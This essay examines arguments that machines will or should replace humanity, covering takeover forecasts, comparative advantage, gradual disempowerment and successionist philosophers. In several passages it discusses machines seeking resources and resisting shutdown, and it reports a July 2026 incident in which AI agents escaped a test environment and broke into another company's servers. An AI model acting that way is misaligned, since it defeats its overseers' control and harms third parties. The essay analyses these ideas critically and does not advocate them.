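The cybernetics researcher Kevin Warwick argued in his 1997 book *March of the Machines* that a takeover by machines was almost inevitable, and that humans would in time become "merely an insignificant historical dot". He expected businesses to keep automating because it was profitable, and rival armies to give their weapons more and more autonomy. He also thought machines could expand their minds almost without limit, while humans could not. Even if machines didn't start out wanting to take over, some might modify themselves, and any that developed something like a will to survive would be harder to switch off.

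John Durant replied in the *New Statesman* that "we use the machines; they don't use us". That was true in 1997, but it is no reason to think the arrangement will last. V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva made a better objection when they discussed the book in the journal *Human Physiology* in 2000. They said people could use other machines against any that rebelled. This would work well against one faulty machine, but less well if engineers had trained all the machines the same way and given them the same fault.

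Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and reward. He gave a shorter argument in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in 2025:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
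3. They won't stop at the human level, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable, and he thinks people should welcome it.

Nobody governs humanity as a whole, which makes it hard but not impossible to stop a technology everywhere. Governments needn't agree on how to run the world in order to ban one thing. Governments that agreed on little else signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A ban on superintelligence would be harder, because armies didn't want those chemicals and industry had substitutes for them.

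Sutton may not need the claim that researchers will work out how intelligence works. Engineers already build systems they don't understand, so succession could happen without that discovery, and nobody would then understand the successors. Machines have already surpassed people in Go and parts of mathematics, and given enough time they seem likely to do so elsewhere unless people decide to stop developing them.

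The most doubtful claim is that the most intelligent things gain power. It fits the relation between species, since chimpanzees now survive largely where people let them, but it fits relations among people badly. Great physicists rarely run countries, and many fortunes come from inheritance or luck. Sutton could answer that people differ very little in intelligence compared with the gap between a person and a superintelligence. But people have laws, property and police, which chimpanzees lacked when we arrived.

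*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known argument that people will stay in charge. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they complain that the word "intelligence" conflates capability with power. A program might know exactly how to run a bank, for example, but be unable to open one because it has no money, premises or licence. This is a good reason not to infer power from capability, but it is less reassuring about the long run, because people can give a program money, premises and a licence.

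Sutton's conclusion also covers people who use AI to enhance themselves, and many of us would not call that replacement. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, describes a race between people equipped with AI and AI acting alone, and thinks we can ensure that people win. Chess is a discouraging precedent. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, a good player with a program could beat the program alone, but programs later became so strong that the player had little to add.

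AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024), written mainly by Katja Grace, applies even if machines are only cheaper or faster at making decisions, and not more intelligent in every way. People would hand over most decisions in which competence matters. Machines would also acquire decisions that nobody had given them, because they would be good at manipulating situations. If machines make most decisions, on this argument, people lose control of the future, and the future will be bad by human standards.

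The main counterargument AI Impacts lists is that people already own software that is far better than they are at some things, and it hasn't disempowered them. A satnav makes hundreds of decisions on a long drive, but the driver chooses the destination. So the number of decisions a machine makes matters less than whether people still choose the goals and can tell whether the machine is pursuing them. This is easy to tell with a satnav, because drivers can see whether they have reached their destination.

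Controlling machines that surpass people can be very hard. Ajeya Cotra, whom AI Impacts quotes, imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Many adults apply, and the child can't tell which are honest and which are only good at interviews. Even though the child is formally in charge, they may have no real control over the company.

The step about manipulation is open to challenge. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the testable prediction that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that nothing in evolution would have pushed human forecasting to its limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that people's abilities depend more on learning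 and tools than on biology, so human performance will improve too. Even if their prediction is right, a machine only as persuasive as a good salesman could talk to a hundred million people at once.

### Would machines want power?

Steven Pinker argues that our appetite for dominance and resources comes from natural selection, and that a superintelligent machine wouldn't necessarily share it. Yann LeCun sees no reason to build robots with drives such as self-preservation, and says that AI would not want to take control.

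The usual reply comes from Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher. A machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible could make more if it had more steel and factories, and it would make none if someone switched it off. It would therefore have reason to acquire resources and protect itself, even though it cared about neither for its own sake. Many other goals would give a machine the same reasons. Pinker and LeCun may well be right that machines won't lust for power, but on this view machines could pursue it anyway.

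Something like this happened on a small scale in the July 2026 incident that Fenoglio discusses. OpenAI's agents found an unexpected way to communicate, got access to the internet and broke into another company's servers. Access to other computers helped with the goal they had, although nobody had given them a drive to expand.

However, the paperclip example works partly because "as many as possible" has no stopping point. A machine that has to book a train ticket gains nothing from owning a power station. Engineers can also train machines to respect limits, and a machine that gave those limits enough weight would give up resources it could have taken. So the danger depends on which goals engineers manage to give their machines, and the July incident suggests that they don't yet fully control this.

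Pinker's appeal to natural selection can also be used against him. Companies copy and develop the systems that customers prefer, which is a kind of selection. If people do the selecting, it may favour obedience, as it did when farmers bred sheepdogs from the descendants of wolves. But if programs could copy themselves from one computer to another, the ones that were hardest to delete would become the most common, as Warwick feared. Pinker's argument is therefore strongest when people decide which machines get copied.

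Machines could also gain power without wanting or seizing it, if people handed it over one job at a time. That would depend on whether anyone still had a reason to employ people.

### Comparative advantage

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) accepts that machines may become better than people at every task, but thinks people might still have good jobs. His reason is comparative advantage, an idea economists first used to explain why a country that is worse than another at making everything can still gain from trade.

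Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or do 20 repairs, while a person can write one report or do one repair. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to do one repair, it could write five reports. If its owner gives the person three reports to do the repair instead, both gain. The owner ends up with two more reports than if the machine had done the repair, and the person gets three reports for an hour in which they could have written one.

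So the person still has something to trade, but they may not be able to live on what it earns. If anyone can rent as many machine-hours as they like for $1 each, competition will bring the price of a report down to 1 cent and a repair down to 5 cents. Nobody will then pay a person more than 5 cents for a repair, so the person's hour also sells for 5 cents. The trade is still worth making, since 5 cents buys five reports. But the person also needs food, fuel and somewhere to live, which depend on land and energy that the machines may be using too.

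This changes when machine-hours are scarce. Suppose people want reports so badly that a machine-hour rents for $400, which makes a report cost $4. No owner will move a machine from reports to repairs unless each repair brings in at least $20, so a person who does repairs can charge up to $20 for one. In general, the person can earn up to a twentieth of the price of a machine-hour for each hour of work, because the machine does repairs 20 times as fast. If engineers doubled the machine's speed at repairs while the rent stayed at $400, the most the person could charge for a repair would fall to $10.

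People's wages in such a world would therefore depend on how expensive machine-hours were. Noah Smith argues that machine-hours will never become too cheap, because however many machines there are, they make society richer, which increases demand for them and so raises the value of their time. But if companies can build another machine whenever a machine-hour rents for more than it costs to supply, they will meet extra demand by building more, and the rent will fall back towards that cost. Smith's argument works only if something limits the supply of machines, as he says in his 2026 introduction, where he mentions shortages of computing power and legal restrictions on data centres. He also points out that the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years.

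For now, machine-hours are scarce. Tunguz, in *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox*, quotes the heads of Alphabet and Amazon, who both said in mid-2026 that they couldn't meet demand for computing power. Demand can also grow quickly. According to OpenAI figures in Tunguz's *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, the median researcher at the company used $14 of AI a day in late March and more than $600 a day by mid-August. But a shortage that lasts a few years while companies build data centres doesn't guarantee a permanent one.

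Other writers say the theory is no reason for comfort. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that it implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Noah Smith's original 2024 post, calls the argument "bunk" because it relies on simplifying assumptions that fail in a world of very capable AI. The 5-cent example supports the complaint about wages by showing that people could starve even if the theory is true, but it doesn't show that the theory is false.

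Rising wages might also be weak evidence that people's jobs are safe. In a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Noah Smith describes, people's work remains valuable as long as there are a few tasks machines can't do, because everything else depends on those tasks. In the model, wages can rise for years while machines take over more work, then collapse when machines take over the last of it.

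Some customers will always want a person. *On comparative advantage and AGI* gives the examples of entertainment, professional sport and companionship. Crowds still follow human chess champions, even though a program on a phone could beat them. But only a few players make a living from chess, and there may not be enough jobs of this kind for everyone who wants one. Preferences can also change. Some people already have AI romantic partners, which can be far more patient than most human ones.

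### What has happened to jobs so far

By late 2026 AI had not caused mass unemployment. About a quarter of US businesses were using it, including more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). "Using AI" can mean anything from one employee with a chatbot to a fully automated department, so these figures measure how widely AI has spread but not how much work it has taken over.

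Programming is the most useful case to examine because AI is very good at it and few regulations limit its use. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Narayanan's explanation for gaps like this is that writing and debugging code is perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build and delivering the result, which includes testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and answering for it when it fails. If the coding third becomes 2.8 times as fast (a rise of 180 per cent) and the rest stays the same, the whole job takes about 79 per cent as long, which allows about 27 per cent more releases. This is close to the measured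 30 per cent, though partly by luck, since "a third" is a rough estimate and 180 per cent is the largest effect in the study. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only half.

More output per worker needn't mean fewer workers, because customers buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Narayanan reports that employment of translators has stayed more or less stable, although machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago. He also mentions cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. Teller numbers have since fallen as customers moved to banking by phone. A machine that does part of a job can increase demand for people to do the rest, but that demand falls if another machine takes over the remaining work.

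In an essay that Willison (2026) summarises, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it reaches some threshold of ability. The employment data so far mostly support them. However, researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab reported in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers, while overall employment kept growing. If companies stop hiring beginners, a profession can shrink for years with hardly any layoffs.

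The evidence also comes from machines that can't yet do the whole job. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, but better. If it will, deciding and delivering won't protect people from being replaced, because companies can pay people to be recorded doing those things and train the next model on the recordings. This seems right about work that customers judge only by its results, but it ignores jobs in which they are paying for a person.

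### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. Researchers have to invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, and individuals have to learn to use them. Organisations and laws then have to adapt, which is often the slowest step. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved knows the drawbacks.

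People often don't use AI abilities that are already available. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore say that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, since they already expect abilities to advance quickly. The proofs of autumn 2026 are a breakthrough of this kind and don't refute their view.

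Unreliability also slows the replacement of people by machines. The models tested on *Humanity's First Exam* were usually right but failed unpredictably, and an employer can't safely leave such a model to work unsupervised. Narayanan and his team found that the accuracy of leading models rose greatly over about two years, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that as machines do more of the thinking, people's jobs will increasingly consist of controlling the machines. Narayanan compares the worker of the future to a crane operator, who decides where loads go while the crane does the lifting. He says that a world in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would already be a dystopia, even if the systems had excellent values, and that governments should prevent it.

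Their forecast of human control is therefore partly a recommendation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say that institutions give stability during the change but need serious reform to keep doing their job. In their 2025 *Guide*, Narayanan and Kapoor are more relaxed about control, which they say doesn't even seem particularly hard to achieve, whether or not the machines have the right goals. That became harder to believe after OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment the following July.

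They also decline to predict what will happen once AI is far more advanced than it is now. "What comes after it? We do not know," they write in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. In a note to the *Guide* they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI begins to improve itself. METR's findings at Anthropic make such self-improvement less remote than it was. They therefore argue only that replacement won't happen soon, and leave the long run open.

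### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, agree that change may be slow but deny that this makes it safe. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because these systems can't work without people. About 60 per cent of US national income goes to workers, and consumers' spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, so companies need people both to make things and to buy them. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which is partly why rulers came to offer schooling and the vote.

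If machines did the work, that dependence would end. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have little to gain from keeping its citizens educated or content. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but one that machines could spread by themselves might survive any amount of harm to people. These changes would make each other worse, because companies grown rich from AI could spend the money on changing laws and opinions in their favour.

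This requires only competition, not a machine that wants power. A company that had people check every decision would be slower than its rivals and lose business to them. A law could bind all the companies at once, as safety laws do now, which is roughly what Narayanan wants. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the companies will lobby against such a law, and a country that passed it might fall behind one that didn't.

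They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer, perhaps through investments or a state basic income, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities, even though the world looks wealthy by economic measures.

States that depend on oil revenue are a partial test of the argument. Several of them tax their citizens lightly and give them little say in government, which fits the argument well. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one for more than half a century since, so institutions can evidently outlast the conditions that helped create them. Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, however, so it hasn't faced the situation that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

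*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like this one for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while people gradually lose influence. The people losing out might themselves interrupt it. If unemployment came well before people lost political power, voters would have both the motive and the means to stop the process. But people might see no reason to act while relative disempowerment was making them richer, and if Korinek and Suh's model is right, wages might not collapse until machines were already doing nearly everything.

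Survival depends on the same question of timing. Noah Smith accepts that owners of AI could in theory bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford food. He notes that car owners did something similar to horses, though the cost of feed mattered less than the rising value of city land and people's time. He doubts that it would happen to us, because governments would tax the owners or limit the machines' use of energy. But governments do this when they answer to the people going hungry. One of his own examples is a famine in late nineteenth-century India that killed millions, and growing cash crops is thought to have made it worse. India was then under British rule, and the people who starved had no vote.

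## The case that machine successors would be better than people

A few writers think that machines might live better lives than we do, or do more with the universe, and that we should let them take our place or even help them do it. They disagree with most people who worry about replacement, who assume that if it is bad for humanity, it is bad overall.

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls them "AI successionists". The label is loose, and Émile Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that it hides another group, who also want posthumans to take over from our species but want to become those posthumans themselves rather than be replaced by separate AIs. Successionism is also different from resignation. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo describes a conversation with someone at a big AI company who expected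 a superintelligence to rule people permanently. He didn't want this but thought it much better than everyone dying, and he could still believe that people would make better rulers.

Those who do welcome successors disagree about why, and their reasons matter because they would lead them to accept different machines.

### Children of the mind

Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s* shows why this didn't dismay him. We inherit both genes and a culture, which we store in our brains, in libraries and increasingly in computers. A person's genes usually survive in children and other relatives, but much of what the person learned dies with them. Culture has always needed human bodies to survive. Our DNA would be "out of a job" once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves,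 because culture could then continue without us.

On this account, the machines would be our heirs because they carried on our culture, whether or not they were happier than we are. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), Moravec described a long retirement for the human race rather than its immediate disappearance. Taxes on robot-run companies would pay people a pension, eventually almost from birth. People would keep the vote, and the robots would serve them willingly because engineers had built them to enjoy it. By the time robots could reason like people, he said, humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, depending on your point of view.

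Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, imagined a more gradual change in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994). Surgeons already replaced some worn-out body parts, and he expected them to replace parts of the brain too, until people had turned themselves into machines. These machines might think a million times faster than we do, so half a minute would seem as long as a year. Minsky answered the question in his title with "Yes, but they will be our children", and he saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them".

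People could become machines, or new machines could replace them. If surgeons could replace your brain piece by piece with artificial parts without killing you, you would become a machine. A robot built from scratch would be somebody else. You might be proud of it, as parents are of their children, but most parents don't think having children makes up for their own deaths, let alone the deaths of everyone they know.

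John Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* explains why such descendants might matter to us now. Danaher borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. Suppose you will live to a normal age, but you know that an asteroid will kill everyone else 30 days after your death. You lose nothing in your own lifetime, yet much of what you do would probably seem pointless. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in finding a cure that nobody would be alive to use. Danaher concludes that some of the meaning in our lives comes from the people who will live after us, and argues that these successors needn't be human if they care about similar things. Machines that didn't get ill might also be more likely to survive.

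This argument is based on the interests of people alive today, and it doesn't depend on the machines being happier than human children would have been. But it is a stronger reason to have artificial descendants alongside human ones than to have them instead of human ones. A world with both would be more likely to have someone left, since a disease might kill all the humans or a software fault might kill all the machines.

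### The next stage of the universe

Richard Sutton, who thinks succession is inevitable, also thinks we should be proud of it. He asked Patel to step back from being human and take the universe's point of view. In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed entities. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can make more of their kind without understanding how they work. People understand what they design, so they can change it deliberately and quickly. He expects designed machines to design others. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton says that if we see AI this way, we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

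A later stage isn't always a better one, though. Astronomers expect all the stars to burn out eventually, and that isn't something to be proud of. To show that we should welcome the machines, Sutton needs to explain what is good about them, but he says more about what is wrong with us. He thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. Patel replied that Russians in the early 1900s also had good reason to want change, but should have asked what kind of change they would get.

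Sutton also said that we can choose whether to regard the machines as our offspring. Patel doubted that kinship would be much of a reason to accept them as successors, pointing out that the Nazis were human and that we would be very worried about handing power to a new generation of them.

According to a press article quoted by Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Parents wouldn't, but they do want police and courts that can restrain grown-up children who hurt people. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". Many people who object to extinction would agree with him about DNA, because what they object to is the deaths.

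He told Patel that any change should be voluntary, which is much more reassuring. But this is hard to reconcile with his belief that succession is inevitable, since people can't refuse something that will happen whatever they choose.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher who runs a podcast and symposiums on the subject, argues that advanced AI should aim to create a worthy successor to humanity. He defines this as an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would "gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life, according to a *Wired* article reprinted in part by the Center for Genetics and Society.

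Vox reports that Faggella defended this view at a symposium in New York. He suggested that nothing in the universe may be rarer or more precious than consciousness, which he links with experience and moral value. He compared consciousness to a flame, and humanity to a torch that happens to be carrying it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have joys we can't imagine, Faggella thinks we should let it. The astronomer Martin Rees appeared on his podcast in an episode titled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. According to Faggella's summary of the episode, *Martin Rees*, Rees thinks the real tragedy would be wasting the chance of a far more diverse future, not losing our species.

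Nobody could consistently object to a successor they would gladly prefer, so the remaining questions are whether a particular machine meets Faggella's definition and who decides. The second question matters because a monk and a hedonist would gladly prefer very different successors. His definition also concerns who has the power to determine the future, and people could give up that power and go on living.

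### Successors as insurance

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, don't want machines to replace us. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, and that our extinction would be a loss to the universe, especially if there is no conscious life elsewhere. But they argue that if a slow, unstoppable catastrophe, such as runaway climate change or a series of incurable viruses, were going to kill everyone anyway, we should leave something behind.

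Lavazza and Vilaça suggest humanoid robots that learn to behave like particular people. Their model is Klara, a robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. A mother asks Klara to study her sick daughter so that the robot can take the girl's place if she dies. People probably couldn't build billions of such robots, so someone would have to choose whom to copy and which traits to leave out. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that the world could agree on this and would let a machine-learning algorithm decide. But the algorithm's designers would have to define a flourishing society, and people would disagree about that too.

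If the robots are meant as insurance against human extinction, they only need to be better than having no successors at all, which is a much lower standard than being better than us. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), the philosopher Alexandre Erler raises the worry that the effort would be better spent on preventing extinction. He fairly answers that prevention may fail and that it would be irresponsible to have no other plan. There is also a practical difficulty, because the robots would have to run power stations and chip factories by themselves just after a catastrophe had killed everyone. Lavazza and Vilaça say that AI that can supply its own energy is far off, unless it can build high-performance robots from scratch.

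### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), goes further than Lavazza and Vilaça. He argues that we should bring about our own extinction even if nothing threatens us. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. We will be able to give artificial minds any morally relevant trait that natural minds have, including consciousness, emotion, creativity and whatever free will we have.
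2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out our vices and frailties, such as cruelty, prejudice, desires that nothing can satisfy, and ageing.
3. So we will be able to create beings whose lives are much better than human lives.
4. Land, energy and raw materials are finite, and they would support better lives if they went to these beings instead of to people.
5. If we can make future generations much better off without giving up much ourselves, we should do it, even if this changes who those generations are.
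6. Gradual replacement would cost us comparatively little.
7. So, once we can create such beings, we should arrange for humanity to die out and leave the resources to them.

Shiller calls the fifth step the Future Beneficence Principle, and his paper's moral argument depends mostly on it. He defends it by starting from a more widely accepted claim, that we shouldn't benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain.

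Even this claim is harder to explain than it looks. Suppose a country can burn its coal or build solar plants. The decision affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so two centuries later, each choice would have led to a different set of people. People born into the hotter world can't say that the coal made them worse off, since without it they would never have existed. Yet most of us think it would be wrong to burn the coal for a small gain. It seems we should care how well future people live, whoever they are.

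Shiller then argues that if we have a reason not to make the future worse, we also have a reason to make it better. He answers the objection that harming people is worse than failing to help them by saying that this distinction is suspect in general and particularly hard to apply here. If our choice determines who will exist, we can't lower any particular person's well-being. We can only choose between a population that lives well and one that lives less well, and a reason to avoid the lower level of well-being is equally a reason to choose the higher one.

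He also points out that almost any large policy will help some people in the distant future and harm others. If only the harms counted, we would have to reject nearly all such policies, even those that do far more good than harm.

Shiller concludes only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" for our species to do, which is milder than "engineer our extinction" sounds. He doesn't say that refusing would be wrong, or that anyone should stop people from having children. He says that nobody should force replacement on people who don't want it, and he isn't asking anyone to commit suicide. Each generation of humans could be smaller than the last, and the final one would have its artificial descendants for company.

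In a footnote, though, Shiller says that a stronger thesis is about as plausible: that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth for the same reason. Many readers will take this as evidence that the argument went wrong earlier. He writes that sceptics may read the whole paper as a reason to reject one of its assumptions, so long as they say which one.

### The objections Shiller answers

One objection is that our imperfections may make our lives better, because achievements are worth more when they are difficult. Shiller agrees that a life without obstacles might be happy but meaningless. But it would be an extraordinary coincidence if we had exactly the right amount of misery. Parents don't teach their children to manage money badly so that financial security will mean more to them later. If some imperfections are good for a life, engineers could build them into our successors.

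Shiller argues that replacing people will probably be easier than improving them, because nobody designed our bodies to be repaired. Improved humans would also still need food and space. He noted in 2017 that AI was advancing much faster than our ability to cure our bad traits, and that comparison seems to support his argument even more strongly now.

Shiller also considers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity, as pandas and blue whales do. He replies that artificial beings could be far more varied than people, who all have much the same bodies and interests. He adds that it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives just for variety, and that if diversity does require humans, a small number would be enough.

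He puts much of the remaining resistance down to bias in favour of our own species.

### Would anyone be there?

Shiller assumes that machines will equal or surpass us in every kind of thinking, and thought it reasonable to guess that this would happen by 2100. Penrose denies that any computer could, as do Landgrebe and Smith. If they are right, the successors Shiller describes will never exist and there is nothing to decide. But a successor doesn't have to be cleverer than us to have a better life. A machine of ordinary intelligence that was always healthy, kind and content might qualify, so someone who expects AI to stop at about the human level still has to answer Shiller. Searle's argument threatens Shiller's more directly, because if Searle is right, machines could surpass us at everything without experiencing anything.

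Imagine two populations of machines that behave in exactly the same way. Both prove theorems, write novels and repair their damaged members. In the first population, the machines enjoy the novels and are frightened when they break down. In the second, they feel nothing at all. The writers would judge them differently:

| Writer | Machines with experiences | Machines without experiences |
|---|---|---|
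| Moravec | Heirs to our culture | Also heirs, though he expected such machines to be conscious |
| Minsky | Our children | Would probably deny that they could differ from the first population |
| Sutton | The next stage of the universe | Also the next stage |
| Faggella | Worthy, if they are wise enough | Unworthy, because the flame has gone out |
| Lavazza and Vilaça | The best heirs, if people are dying out anyway | A partial success, and better than nobody |
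| Shiller | Should replace us, if their lives are much better than ours | No case for replacing us |

Minsky thought that philosophers who say machines lack consciousness assume "some magical spark that has no detectable properties". He thought that if you saw a machine handle problems as flexibly as a person does, you would certainly think it was conscious. Even if you did, you might be wrong. Sutton may care about experience too, but his four stages leave it out, so he would need a reason beyond them to prefer the first population.

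Lavazza and Vilaça say that successors without experiences could still behave morally, preserve our knowledge and perhaps restart biological life from chemicals, and that this life might one day evolve into something that could feel. Restarting life seems the best reason to build such successors, but it makes them valuable mainly as a way of bringing back conscious beings.

Erler is doubtful about the rest. On some theories, knowledge, friendship and achievement are good for you even if you don't experience them. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of anything, even if we learned to play the piano brilliantly. He also imagines a world full of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, making great advances in science and art with nobody conscious to notice. It is hard to see who would benefit. Erler concludes that Lavazza and Vilaça's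 argument works much better as a case for developing conscious AI.

The two populations also look the same from outside. Shiller expects the successors to be conscious mainly because artificial parts can increasingly do the work of neurons. If engineers combined enough of these parts in the right structure, the result would act as we do for similar reasons, and we would be under pressure to conclude that it also felt as we do. We reason similarly about animals. The argument is fairly good for a machine that closely copies a brain, but weaker for a language model, which learned to talk about feelings from what people wrote about theirs.

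That makes the obvious tests unreliable. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed asking a machine about ideas such as reincarnation and swapping bodies, which someone with an inner life can easily grasp. Lavazza and Vilaça think that advanced language models could easily pass, unless their training prevented it, and might still feel nothing. Shiller calls it "a very reasonable stance" to doubt that we could ever know, but warns that anyone who relies on this doubt may have to give it up when we understand minds better.

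### Would the makers get the machines they wanted?

Shiller thinks we can leave human vices out of our successors because those vices came from evolution, which favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. An intelligent being doesn't have to be cruel, but that doesn't mean engineers know how to make one that isn't. They train language models on human writing, which contains our vices, and then try to discourage the bad behaviour. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 suggests that this doesn't always work.

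The machines might also change after people were gone. Lavazza and Vilaça worry that in a harsh environment their robots could start competing for energy and become aggressive. If the machines copied themselves, natural selection could bring back the traits that Shiller wants to remove. He hopes for a "perpetual utopia", but even a 1 per cent risk of losing it each century would give it about a 50 per cent chance of ending within 7,000 years.

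If engineers *could* choose every trait, they could also make machines that were happy to share the planet with us, as Moravec imagined. The more control Shiller assumes engineers have, the less reason there is to think that people must make way for good machines.

Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a superintelligence that destroyed humanity might still be a "super-successor", since people would have created and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother but had both good and bad descendants. Erler doubts this would be true of the machines that companies are actually making. In the usual accounts of such a disaster, a powerful and probably unconscious system pursues a goal that people gave it, in a way they didn't foresee. It might, for example, infect everyone with cancer to find a cure as quickly as possible. Its makers designed it as a tool and never tried to give it a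 life worth living, so it would have one only by great luck.

A researcher from a major AI company told Vox that he was "okay with" human extinction, because AIs learn from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. A language model does take in more of our culture than any person could, but it can learn everything people have written about kindness without being kind, just as a fraudster can know a great deal about honesty. So someone could fully accept Shiller's argument and still want to stop the machines companies are building now.

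### Comparing populations that might exist

Shiller leaves open *why* we should care about the well-being of future generations. Perhaps we should want as much well-being as possible in total, or perhaps we should want whoever exists to live as well as possible. Some made-up figures show what these views imply. Suppose we score lives from 0, for a life just barely worth living, to 100, for the best possible. People average 60 and machines 90, and a machine uses a tenth of the resources a person does. Earth could then support any of these populations:

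| | People only | Machines only | People keep 1 per cent of the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 billion | 0 | 100 million |
| Machines | 0 | 100 billion | 99 billion |
| Total well-being | 600 billion | 9,000 billion | 8,916 billion |
| Average well-being | 60 | 90 | Almost 90 |

The machines would have far higher total and average wellbeing than people. But some philosophers think that an outcome can only be better if it is better *for* someone. On this view, we have no reason to create the machines for their own sake, because if we never built them, none would exist to be worse off.

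Shiller considers it extreme to say that we owe future generations little, and that view would be hard to reconcile with our judgement about the coal. A more moderate position is that we owe them decent lives but not the best possible ones. This would forbid us to ruin the climate but allow us to leave the world to people whose quality of life is 60. Shiller could object that it would still seem wrong to burn coal for a trivial gain if this lowered the average from 90 to 60. That is a strong reply, but it concerns what we may take from the future for ourselves. It is less clear that we have to give up having a human future at all.

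His argument about policies with mixed effects also does not establish his conclusion. The philosopher Jeff McMahan distinguishes benefits that make up for harms from benefits that give us a reason to act. The good parts of a child's life can make it acceptable to have the child, by making up for the painful parts, without giving anyone a reason to do so. If so, future benefits can count in favour of a policy that also does harm, even though we have no duty to fill the world with happy beings.

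People who do want to maximise the total face a further problem, because their view may favour the machines even if the machines probably aren't conscious. With the figures above, the machines' world is worth 15 times ours if they have experiences and nothing if they don't. A one-in-ten chance that they do would give it an expected value of 900 billion, compared with 600 billion for people. People who want to maximise the total would then have to accept a 90 per cent chance of a planet on which nobody feels anything. Shiller doesn't recommend this gamble, since he assumes that the machines will be conscious. There would also be no need to hurry, because if the machines' world could last for millions of years, people could spend a thousand years finding out whether the machines would be conscious and lose very little of the total.

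### Do the last people have to go?

The table also suggests that Shiller's principle doesn't support extinction. It applies where we can *greatly* improve the future with little sacrifice on our part. Moving from a world in which people keep 1 per cent of the resources to one with no people raises the total by less than 1 per cent, but requires humanity to end. Shiller accepts that we might keep "a token number" of humans for the sake of diversity, which on these figures could be 100 million.

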